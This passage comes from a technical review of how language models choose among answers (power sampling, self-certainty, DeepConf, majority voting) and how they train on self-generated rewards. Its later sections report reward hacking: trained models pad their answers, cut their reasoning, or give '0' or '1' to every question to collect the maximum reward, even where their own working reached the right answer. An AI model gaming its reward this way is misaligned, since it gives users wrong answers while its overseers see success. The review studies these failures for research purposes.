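They therefore adjust the exponent for each question, raising it when the most frequent answers also tend to be the most probable. This method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for fixed power sampling. But the adaptive method also takes a majority vote at the end, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over ordinary samples from the same model scored 78.9%.

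Sharpening can also favour a wrong answer when the correct answer's probability is split among several solutions. Suppose three correct solutions have probability 0.2 each and one wrong solution has 0.4. The correct answer has a total probability of 60%, but sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ reduces it to 16%, because it raises each solution's probability to the power $\alpha$ before adding up the probabilities for each answer.

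Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found losses of this kind in three newer models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They drew eight samples per problem and compared an equal vote with a vote weighted to imitate the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, including every test on mathematics and physics. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on olympiad mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single random sample.

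With so few samples, this weighting is close to choosing the most probable sample. If two solutions differ by 10 in log-likelihood, the more probable one gets about $10^{13}$ times the weight. The weights also use total log-likelihood, so they may favour short solutions as well as likely answers. The same weighting improved two of the three models on programming tasks, so the harm depends on the task and the model.

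### Which tasks suit sharpening

Favouring likely answers improves accuracy most on problems with short answers that a program can check. A program that checks only the final number does not penalise a solution for being dull, oddly worded or nearly identical to every other sample. Many solutions can also lead to the same number, so a search for probable text can succeed without finding a particular wording. Essays and advice have no such final answer, and their wording is part of their quality.

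Karan and Du also tested open-ended requests, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling raised the win rate against GPT-4-turbo's own answers from 7.1% to 8.6%, while a low temperature reduced it to 5.3%. For Phi-3.5-mini, a low temperature did slightly better than power sampling. These effects were small and inconsistent, whereas the same Qwen model gained more than 20 points on mathematics.

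The model must also be capable enough for the right answer to stand out. This can happen even when most of its answers are wrong. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right in only 39% of ordinary samples on MATH500 and still gained over 30 points. On GPQA, where guessing among four choices scores 25%, the same model started at 28.6% and gained little from any method. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, Zhou and colleagues' best method raised a related model from 4.8% to only 13.1%.

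At the other extreme, a model's earlier training may leave little room for further sharpening. Ji and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. Their method raised its MATH500 score only from 49.2% to 50.2%, and a low temperature reduced it to 41.2%. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the same method also raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter base model from 57.7% to 74.8%.

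Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could strengthen a model's biases or bring out hazardous knowledge as effectively as it improves performance in mathematics. They recommend using it on base models only after safety filtering or instruction tuning.

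## What do confidence scores and majority votes miss?

Certainty scores and majority votes are the main alternatives to likelihood for choosing among finished answers. Developers also use both as training rewards, so their faults matter beyond selection.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. For an output of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

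$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr),$$

where $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at step $i$. A uniform distribution gives every token a probability of $1/V$, which makes each term zero. Tokens below $1/V$ raise the score, and tokens above it lower the score slightly. At each step, the result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one.

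Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, however improbable it is. The score therefore depends mostly on how firmly the model ruled out the unlikely tokens. A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show this:

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty of the step |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005 | 1.61 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

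The score is far higher in the third row, where two tokens are almost tied, than in the second, where one token is clearly the most likely. A near-tie between two good wordings lowers the score only slightly, as long as the model gives almost no probability to anything else.

Kang, Zhao and Song compared self-certainty with perplexity on competition mathematics, using 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Correct answers had higher self-certainty on average. Perplexity hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and it favoured responses that contained no answer, which received low self-certainty scores. Many of these responses repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled without finishing, much like the high-likelihood text in earlier experiments on stories and translation.

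One proposed reason is that an early mistake lowers the model's certainty about later steps, even when those steps follow correctly from the mistake, while perplexity stays about the same. The evidence is a single worked quadratic equation, which illustrates the idea more than it tests it. There is better evidence that perplexity and the other measures tended to favour longer answers, while self-certainty was almost unrelated to length. On a newer set of mathematics problems, self-certainty was also the only measure that kept improving at 32 and 64 samples, while the others levelled off or fell after 16. This comparison excluded outputs with no readable answer, so perplexity's weakness on such outputs cannot explain the result.

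Self-certainty still loses to a majority vote wherever a vote is possible. These are the percentages correct for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 samples per question:

| Method | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH, competition mathematics | CRUXEval, predicting what code prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
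| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |

The weighted vote ranks the $N$ samples by self-certainty and gives the sample ranked $r$-th $(N - r + 1)^p$ votes. With $p = 0$ this is an ordinary vote, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked sample alone determines the answer. The table uses $p = 1.2$, which gained at most 0.7 points over the ordinary vote. With $p = 2$, accuracy on MATH fell to 60.0%.

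Another way of combining the signals is to average the self-certainty of all samples that share an answer and choose the answer with the highest average. This was much less accurate on MATH than taking the first answer, and accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. Under this rule, a rare wrong answer can win if it appears in a single sample that happens to have a very high score, and drawing more samples creates more chances for this to happen.

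Self-certainty is more useful for tasks like programming, where majority voting doesn't work because two correct programs rarely match character for character. On a programming benchmark, choosing outputs by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested.

### Dropping low-confidence reasoning

An average over a long chain of reasoning can hide the point where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score shorter stretches. Their method, DeepConf, works as follows:

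1. At each token, take the $k$ most probable candidates and average their negative log-probabilities. This is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others are then tiny.
2. Average the result over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens.
3. Score the chain by its lowest window, by the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens.
4. Keep the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of chains, and let each vote with a weight equal to its score.

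The table compares a plain vote over all 512 chains with a vote over only the 10% that scored highest on their last 2,048 tokens. HMMT and AIME are mathematics contests.

| Model and contest | Plain vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
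| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 84.5 |

Each of these contests has 30 problems, so one problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. The best-known result, the rise from 97.0% to 99.9%, means solving about one more problem reliably. Fu and colleagues averaged every figure over 64 repeated draws from a large pool of chains, which reduces the effect of luck in the sampling but doesn't increase the number of problems tested.

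Nearly all of the gains and losses come from dropping chains. When every chain was kept and its vote was weighted by its score, average accuracy was 83.2%, almost the same as with the plain vote. Filtering helps when the most confident chains are right more often than the rest, but when they share a wrong answer, it removes the chains that could have outvoted them. The worst case was GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where filtering by average confidence over the whole chain lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%. Filtering by the lowest-confidence window was less erratic. Keeping the top 10% of chains on that score raised accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations and lowered it in 8, with an average gain of 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% was safe but gained only 0.2 points.

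DeepConf can also save computation, because the system can track the lowest window while the model is still writing. It completes 16 chains to set a threshold, then cuts off any later chain whose confidence drops below it. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, this used 67% fewer tokens than 512 complete chains and was more accurate. Cutting off individual chains saved about 30% of the tokens, and stopping at 95% agreement accounted for the other 37 percentage points. A plain vote could use a similar stopping rule without confidence scores.

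### How much of the score is length?

A chain's lowest window confidence tends to be lower when the chain is longer, because there are more windows. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested how much this matters, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to generate 16 chains for each of 500 problems. The test measured how often a score ranked a correct chain above an incorrect one for the same problem, where chance is 50%.

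DeepConf's lowest-window score did this 58.5% of the time on competition problems, while ranking the chains from shortest to longest did it 71.5% of the time. On school mathematics the two methods were nearly equal, at 62.5% for the confidence score and 63.6% for length. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could predict, the score's success rate fell to 48.6% on competition problems and 52.0% on school mathematics, which is no better than chance.

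The same drop appears inside a single chain. On the competition problems, the lowest window's score fell by 0.74 as the measured stretch grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the confidence values of the same tokens, the score fell by only 0.15. Confidence drifts slowly over a long text, which can pull down a whole window, while shuffled values mostly cancel out. The score can therefore fall in a long chain that contains no mistake.

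Short chains are right more often in this data, so a score that tracks length will help with selection. But length can be measured directly by counting tokens, and a token count is not evidence of how certain the model was. The direction of the length bias also varies. Kang, Zhao and Song found that most of their measures favoured longer answers in a model that doesn't write long reasoning chains.

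Only 31 of the competition problems in the audit had both a right and a wrong chain to compare, and many chains were shorter than one window. DeepConf's largest gains came from bigger models on harder contests, where chains are longer and length may matter more or less. The audit therefore doesn't show that DeepConf fails where gains were reported. Repeating the length check on those models and contests would settle whether it does.

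Cutting chains off early also looked worse than sampling fewer chains on this small model. With half the full compute, sampling fewer chains scored 90.0% on the competition problems, while the best confidence-based rule scored 88.4%. Mallappa warns that the experiment cannot detect differences smaller than about one point.

### Does confidence follow the reasoning?

If a confidence score measures the quality of reasoning, it should become less useful when the links between steps are broken. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, broke these links by shuffling the sentences of each reasoning chain, paraphrasing them one at a time, cutting off the ending, or hiding the earlier steps when scoring each step. They also computed the scores with a model of only half a billion parameters, assuming it could judge fluent wording but not follow a complex argument. Each time, they used the resulting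 scores to choose among the same 10 original answers.

They report an average accuracy loss of less than 1% and conclude that confidence mostly reflects fluent wording. Their detailed results show slightly larger losses, about 1.2 points from shuffling and about 1.6 from using the tiny scoring model, averaged over three models, five benchmarks and three confidence scores.

These averages may make the scores look less sensitive to sentence order than they are. Qwen3-8B already got more than 95% of the school and competition problems right, so almost any choice among its answers would have done well. Selection could make more difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Self-certainty chose a correct answer to 52.2% of competition problems when the sentences were in order, and to 46.2% when they were shuffled. In Kang, Zhao and Song's experiments on the same model and a similar set of problems, choosing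 among 8 samples by self-certainty gained about 5.5 points over the first answer, so a loss of 6 points could erase the whole benefit of selection. In other cases, such as graduate-level science questions with the same Llama model, shuffling changed almost nothing.

Kim and Kim also propose a correction, which subtracts half of the score computed without the links between steps. They describe it as an improvement, but in their table comparing the two scores, it did slightly worse than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks when the reasoning was intact.

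Programming is a harsher test because a program can look fluent and still fail. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Knežević and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per problem and tried choosing among them with many scores based on token probabilities, including several from DeepConf. The scores did about as well as choosing at random, and none was reliably better than the others. They used only the 10 most probable tokens at each step, which leaves out most of what self-certainty measures, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier gains on code.

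Their alternative, SCATR, is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations at the end of each answer. They trained it on answers labelled right or wrong from one set of problems, then used it on answers to another set.

| Model and benchmark | Best confidence score | SCATR | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode (programming) | 27.0 | 33.1 | 66.7 |
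| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode (programming) | 83.8 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME | 33.3 | 42.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 93.3 | 89.8 | 97.8 |

The confidence column shows the best confidence score for each benchmark, so a developer who had to pick one in advance might do worse. SCATR beat that score on every programming test but had mixed results in mathematics. For OLMo, a correct program was available for two-thirds of the problems, but both methods missed it in at least half of those cases. SCATR also needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, so it loses much of the convenience of self-scoring.

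### The ceiling on majority voting

A majority vote depends only on how often each answer appears, not on token probabilities. Let $q(a)$ be the total probability of all the model's solutions to a question that end in answer $a$. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples with answer $a$ approaches $q(a)$ as the number of samples grows. If one answer is more probable than any other, the vote will therefore return it with enough samples.

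The result for a single question is therefore all or nothing. Voting accuracy approaches 100% if the most common answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Over a benchmark of $M$ questions it approaches

$$\frac{\text{number of questions whose most common answer is right}}{M}.$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this the modal ceiling. More samples bring the vote closer to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.

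Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, the right answer with probability 0.35, and scattered wrong answers that never repeat with a total probability of 0.25. If the system breaks ties at random, the chances are:

| Samples | Vote is right | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 88% |
| 25 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 28% | over 99.9% |
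| 400 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps at first because it eliminates the scattered answers. That leaves the two common answers, and each extra sample makes the wrong one more likely to win. A developer who tested only 5 samples would conclude that voting worked on this question and that more samples should work better.

Voting can still be very effective because, as with sharpening, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for each of 500 competition problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The right answer appeared in more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got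 wrong, but with many different wrong answers.

At least one sample was correct on 88% of those problems, nearly twice the share that voting solved. With 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, voting solved 87% of the problems, and at least one sample was correct on 100%.

The second figure shows what a perfect checker could achieve, but it can overstate the model's ability because, with enough attempts, some right answers will be lucky. On a question with four choices, 16 blind guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Luck should matter less for mathematics problems with open-ended answers, though it may still play a part with 10,000 attempts.

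### How often does voting hurt?

Voting made small models worse on most of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions and compared the vote's accuracy with the average accuracy of a single sample.

| Model | Questions where voting hurt | One sample, average | Vote of 64, average |
|---|---|---|---|
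| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Average accuracy rose even though accuracy fell on most questions, because voting can gain more on some questions than it can lose on others. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and is not the most common, voting can lose at most 30 points on that question. If it has probability 0.4 and is the most common, voting can gain up to 60. Many small losses and fewer large gains can add up to a modest improvement. Voting is still the better choice here for someone who only wants the most right answers overall, but on most of these questions it made wrong answers more consistent, where a single sample would occasionally have been right.

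Bahuguna had fixed the prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 held-out questions. Both models are small, and neither writes long reasoning. Llama's accuracy was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's results are more informative. The wrong choices in GPQA are written to be plausible, which probably makes a model more likely to settle on one of them.

On these questions, agreement among samples was a poor guide to whether the majority answer was right. When at least 75% of the samples gave the same answer, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common answer among 8 samples if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise voting with all 64. This saved samples but left accuracy almost unchanged.

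### Knowing the question without knowing the answer

The probe that Xi and colleagues trained was better at identifying which questions a model could answer than which of its answers were right. Bahuguna found a similar limit in token probabilities by comparing the probability of each answer letter Qwen wrote with that of the next most probable letter. Across all questions, the ratio was more than 22,000 to 1 in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. That difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question. The probabilities were just as lopsided in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, with typical odds of at least 780 million to 1 in favour of the letter written. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability at that point doesn't help identify right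 answers.

The probe's limit matters more as the number of samples grows. As trivia questions were sampled up to 32 times each, the accuracy of choosing answers with the probe stayed close to that of a majority vote, while the share of questions with at least one correct sample rose further above both. Xi and colleagues found this pattern in two model families and on four sets of questions, and decided to use the probe only to estimate confidence.

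The chain of reasoning may contain more information than its final probabilities. Bahuguna cites experiments in which Iwase and colleagues cut reasoning chains short and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, chains that had reached a right answer returned to their original answer more often than chains that had reached a wrong one. This provides a signal about individual answers but requires a lot of extra sampling.

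Greater accuracy does not remove the problem of shared mistakes. Bahuguna also cites tests in which a different Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, rewording each one several times without changing its meaning. The models answered correctly about nine times in ten. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the rewordings, and in more than three-quarters of those cases it gave the identical wrong answer every time.

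## What happens when a model is trained to be confident?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a sample when its final answer matches a known one. In 2025, several research groups replaced this reward with one based on the model's own scores, called an intrinsic reward. It needs only the question, so developers could in principle train on problems that nobody has solved. The first results were good, but in most experiments the gains did not last.

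### Five rewards and their early results

The widest comparison comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the standard method that uses known answers. They tested five intrinsic rewards:

| Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | A high product of the token probabilities |
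| Mean log-probability | A high average log-probability per token |
| Low token entropy | Next-token distributions with low entropy, on average |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform, on average |
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one among the samples |

Papers in this field often call mean log-probability "trajectory-level entropy", but it is the same length-normalised likelihood that people use to rank finished outputs.

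*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, the best-known method based on self-certainty. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the majority vote and can train on the same questions the model has to answer.

Early gains from such rewards can be large. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty. After 20 steps, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on MATH500 and from 64.9% to 77.8% on school mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes over 32 samples. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on three mathematics contests it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained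 on the true answers.

### How the majority answer takes over

With the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model, the best possible result of training multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and rescales the results. With a majority-vote reward, $r$ is 1 for outputs that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has a total probability of $p$ before the update, its probability afterwards is

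$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ cancels the denominator and leaves a rule for the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is right. Suppose $\beta = 1$, so the multiplier is about 2.72, and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40. The last column covers the case where this answer is wrong and the right one starts at 0.35.

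| Full updates | Majority answer | Right answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Real training moves only part of the way at each step. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every step makes some progress. They checked this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share was 12.7% at the first step, 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On the other three, it started between 7% and 15% and ended above 98%.

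The penalty does little to stop this. In the proof, the reference model is the latest version of the model, so the odds keep multiplying. If the reference were a fixed copy of the original model, the example above would stop at 0.64 with $\beta = 1$, but developers use much weaker penalties. He and colleagues tried $\beta = 0.005$, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about $10^{87}$, so the majority answer would end up with almost all the probability even with a fixed reference. In their experiments, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

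Taken alone, the theorem predicts that accuracy would improve only up to the ceiling on majority voting. If no majority answer ever changed, the trained model would end up giving, on its first attempt, the most common answer among the original model's samples, which would usually be an improvement.

Real training can exceed that ceiling. After He and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a small set of contest problems, single samples from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training. The proof treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one problem can change its answers to others. This can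 also make results far worse than the theorem predicts.

### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model. They trained it on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 math problems, and measured its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is reward hacking.

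The five rewards failed in different ways. Training on sequence probability shortened the answers until they were too brief. Training on mean log-probability or low token entropy led the model to pad its answers with repetitive text. He and colleagues suggest that normalising by length would probably fix the brevity, but mean log-probability is already normalised by length, and training on it produced repetition. Searching for probable text during decoding presents the same dilemma between empty outputs and loops.

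Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. A vote depends only on the final answer, so repeating a phrase does not raise the reward. Self-certainty was the most stable reward when He and colleagues varied the training settings, but it brought little improvement.

They varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples per problem. Voting collapsed sooner with more samples, within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 steps with 16, but it lasted a full pass through the data with 8. A larger vote more reliably identifies the answer the model is most likely to give, and so also pushes the model more strongly towards that answer. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes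 through the data.

He and colleagues conclude that the limit is probably fundamental and not a matter of engineering. Their tuning results are strong evidence that ordinary settings cannot prevent collapse on this model and dataset, but weaker evidence that collapse is inevitable everywhere, because the theorem does not predict it and some models last much longer than others.

The ranking of the rewards also depends on the setting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems. Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every case. On mathematics problems, the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but stayed stable with majority voting.

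### Programs get shorter too

Majority voting rarely works for programs, so certainty scores are the natural intrinsic reward for code. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four of these scores on a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* Two of the researchers had helped develop Intuitor.

The four certainty rewards were self-certainty, low token entropy, mean log-probability and the gap between the two most probable tokens. On a benchmark of recent programming problems, the model rewarded for low token entropy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps. Scores under all four rewards later levelled off or declined, and the self-certainty model was down to 9.3% by step 200. A model rewarded for passing real tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps and was still improving.

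| | Step 10 | Step 100, certainty rewards | Step 100, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |

The outputs shrank even though all four rewards are averaged per token. This is likely because exploratory reasoning contains many uncertain tokens, so leaving it out raises the average. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, and repetition rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0%.

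Jin and colleagues also tried training on self-certainty first and real tests afterwards, but this was not significantly better than using real tests from the start. They recommend finding a way to obtain verifiable rewards, or limiting intrinsic rewards to the early stages of training.

### The same answer to every question

Majority voting also fails if a model learns to give the same answer to every question, because all its samples then agree and receive the full reward. Solving every problem correctly would receive the same reward but is far harder to learn.

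Rahman and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they had trained on majority votes over science problems. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated questions, although its working had reached the correct answer to both. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the working arrived at 68.4 grams. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel turning against friction, and the working arrived at $\tau_0/k$. Both outputs earned the maximum reward.

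The model could still work out these answers, but training had made it give final answers that didn't follow from its reasoning. Checking only the reasoning or only the reward would have missed this, because the reasoning looked competent and the reward looked like that of a successful training run.

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model also stopped showing its working. After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded to every problem with a few meaningless words and the answer 1. The vote scores only the final answer, so the reward did not favor coherent text before it. The reward and the model's divergence from the original both jumped suddenly at the time of the collapse. A developer can see both jumps without labels and could use them as a warning.

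The theorem's assumption fails most clearly here. The original majority answer to a question about grams of sucrose was surely not 0, so training must have replaced the majority answers with a single answer given regardless of the question.

### Which models gain, and from what?

Some models lose accuracy almost from the start. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained several models on self-certainty and tracked their accuracy on MATH500:

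| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B, base | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The base model improved and then got worse, the instruction-tuned model only got worse, and the mathematics model improved throughout the test. The instruction-tuned model's score on school mathematics fell from 86.0% to 74.5%.

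Most of the base model's early gain came from better formatting. MATH500 counts an answer only if it is in the required format. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 291 problems correctly but formatted 31 of those answers wrongly, so 260 counted. After 20 steps, it solved two fewer problems (289) but formatted 288 of the answers correctly, so its score rose by 28. After 40 steps, it solved only 261. (The paper's text says 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261.) An instruction-tuned model already follows the format, so it has less to gain.

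Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from too little confidence to too much. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B often found the right answer and then kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of rewarding low token entropy, it solved the same problems briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it made an arithmetic error finding the remainder of a polynomial division and finished without checking. Under self-certainty training, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" appeared more than a third less often in this model's answers.

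They attribute the differences between models to entropy at the start of training, since models with higher entropy have more uncertainty to lose. To test this, they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions, and the blends with higher entropy gained more. He et al. object that high entropy does not predict how long the gains last. In their tests, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than a version fine-tuned on reasoning, but its rewards had become almost entirely wrong by step 200. The fine-tuned version's rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Both findings can hold, because a model can have room for an early gain without knowing enough mathematics to keep it.

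Earlier training can supply some of that knowledge. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on solutions with written-out reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned version had gained nothing from majority votes, but training on votes improved the accuracy of this fine-tuned model. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the improvement larger. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help. This remedy reintroduces outside supervision, because the researchers used only solutions that reached the correct answer.

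Larger models do not seem to be safer. He et al. found that a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed stable for much longer than one with 4 billion, and Shafayat et al. saw a 14-billion-parameter model collapse on DAPO. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters.

He et al. use how long a model trains before it collapses as a diagnostic. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority-vote training also tended to gain more from training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs, so it could help developers choose a base model. They describe the test as needing no labels, but they define the moment of collapse by comparing the rewards with the true answers.

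### Training on one problem at a time

When a model trains on thousands of problems, its answer to each one sharpens, and the problems also influence each other. To separate these two effects, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time. They picked 25 problems at random from MATH500, rewarded mean log-probability, and made 100 passes over each problem.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was right, but it made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers. In the other three runs, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. For the two problems that improved, it mostly was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at the start.

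Training on one problem can still help with another. He et al. chose six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Although these runs reinforced errors, the models learned to answer two other problems they had previously got wrong. However, these were the same two that had improved under direct training, so the researchers already knew that sharpening could fix them. The result shows that gains can carry over, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

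### Small sets of problems

The number of training problems makes a large difference. He et al. trained the same model on majority votes for 600 steps, using between 32 and 16,384 problems. Accuracy held up with 32 or 128 problems, but reward hacking appeared every time with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs at 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds, training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

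Shafayat et al. offer a convincing explanation. These training methods compare each sample's reward with the average for the same problem. Once all the samples agree, their rewards are equal and the problem no longer changes the model. With a small set, the samples soon agree on every problem and training effectively stops. With a large set, they still disagree on some problems, so training keeps pushing the model towards giving the same answer to every problem. He et al. instead emphasise that small sets change the model less overall. After 600 steps, the model's divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

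This stability suits test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, its accuracy rose and did not fall back, both on those problems and on the 2024 AIME.

Even when training avoids collapse, the answers can be wrong. In their most extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and the samples increasingly agreed with it. Accuracy on the AIME and AMC still improved, which He and colleagues count as evidence that test-time training is safe. This does show that the damage was limited to the training problems, but in test-time training those are the problems the user wants answered.

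Wrong votes may improve other answers through better formatting, since a wrong answer can still teach a model to finish on time and use the right layout. The choice of model may matter too. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models still learned mathematics and science when 70% of the training labels were wrong, while Llama models did noticeably worse when 50% were wrong. The small-set experiments by He and colleagues used a Qwen model, so wrong votes may do more harm in other model families.

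### Ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on larger training sets:

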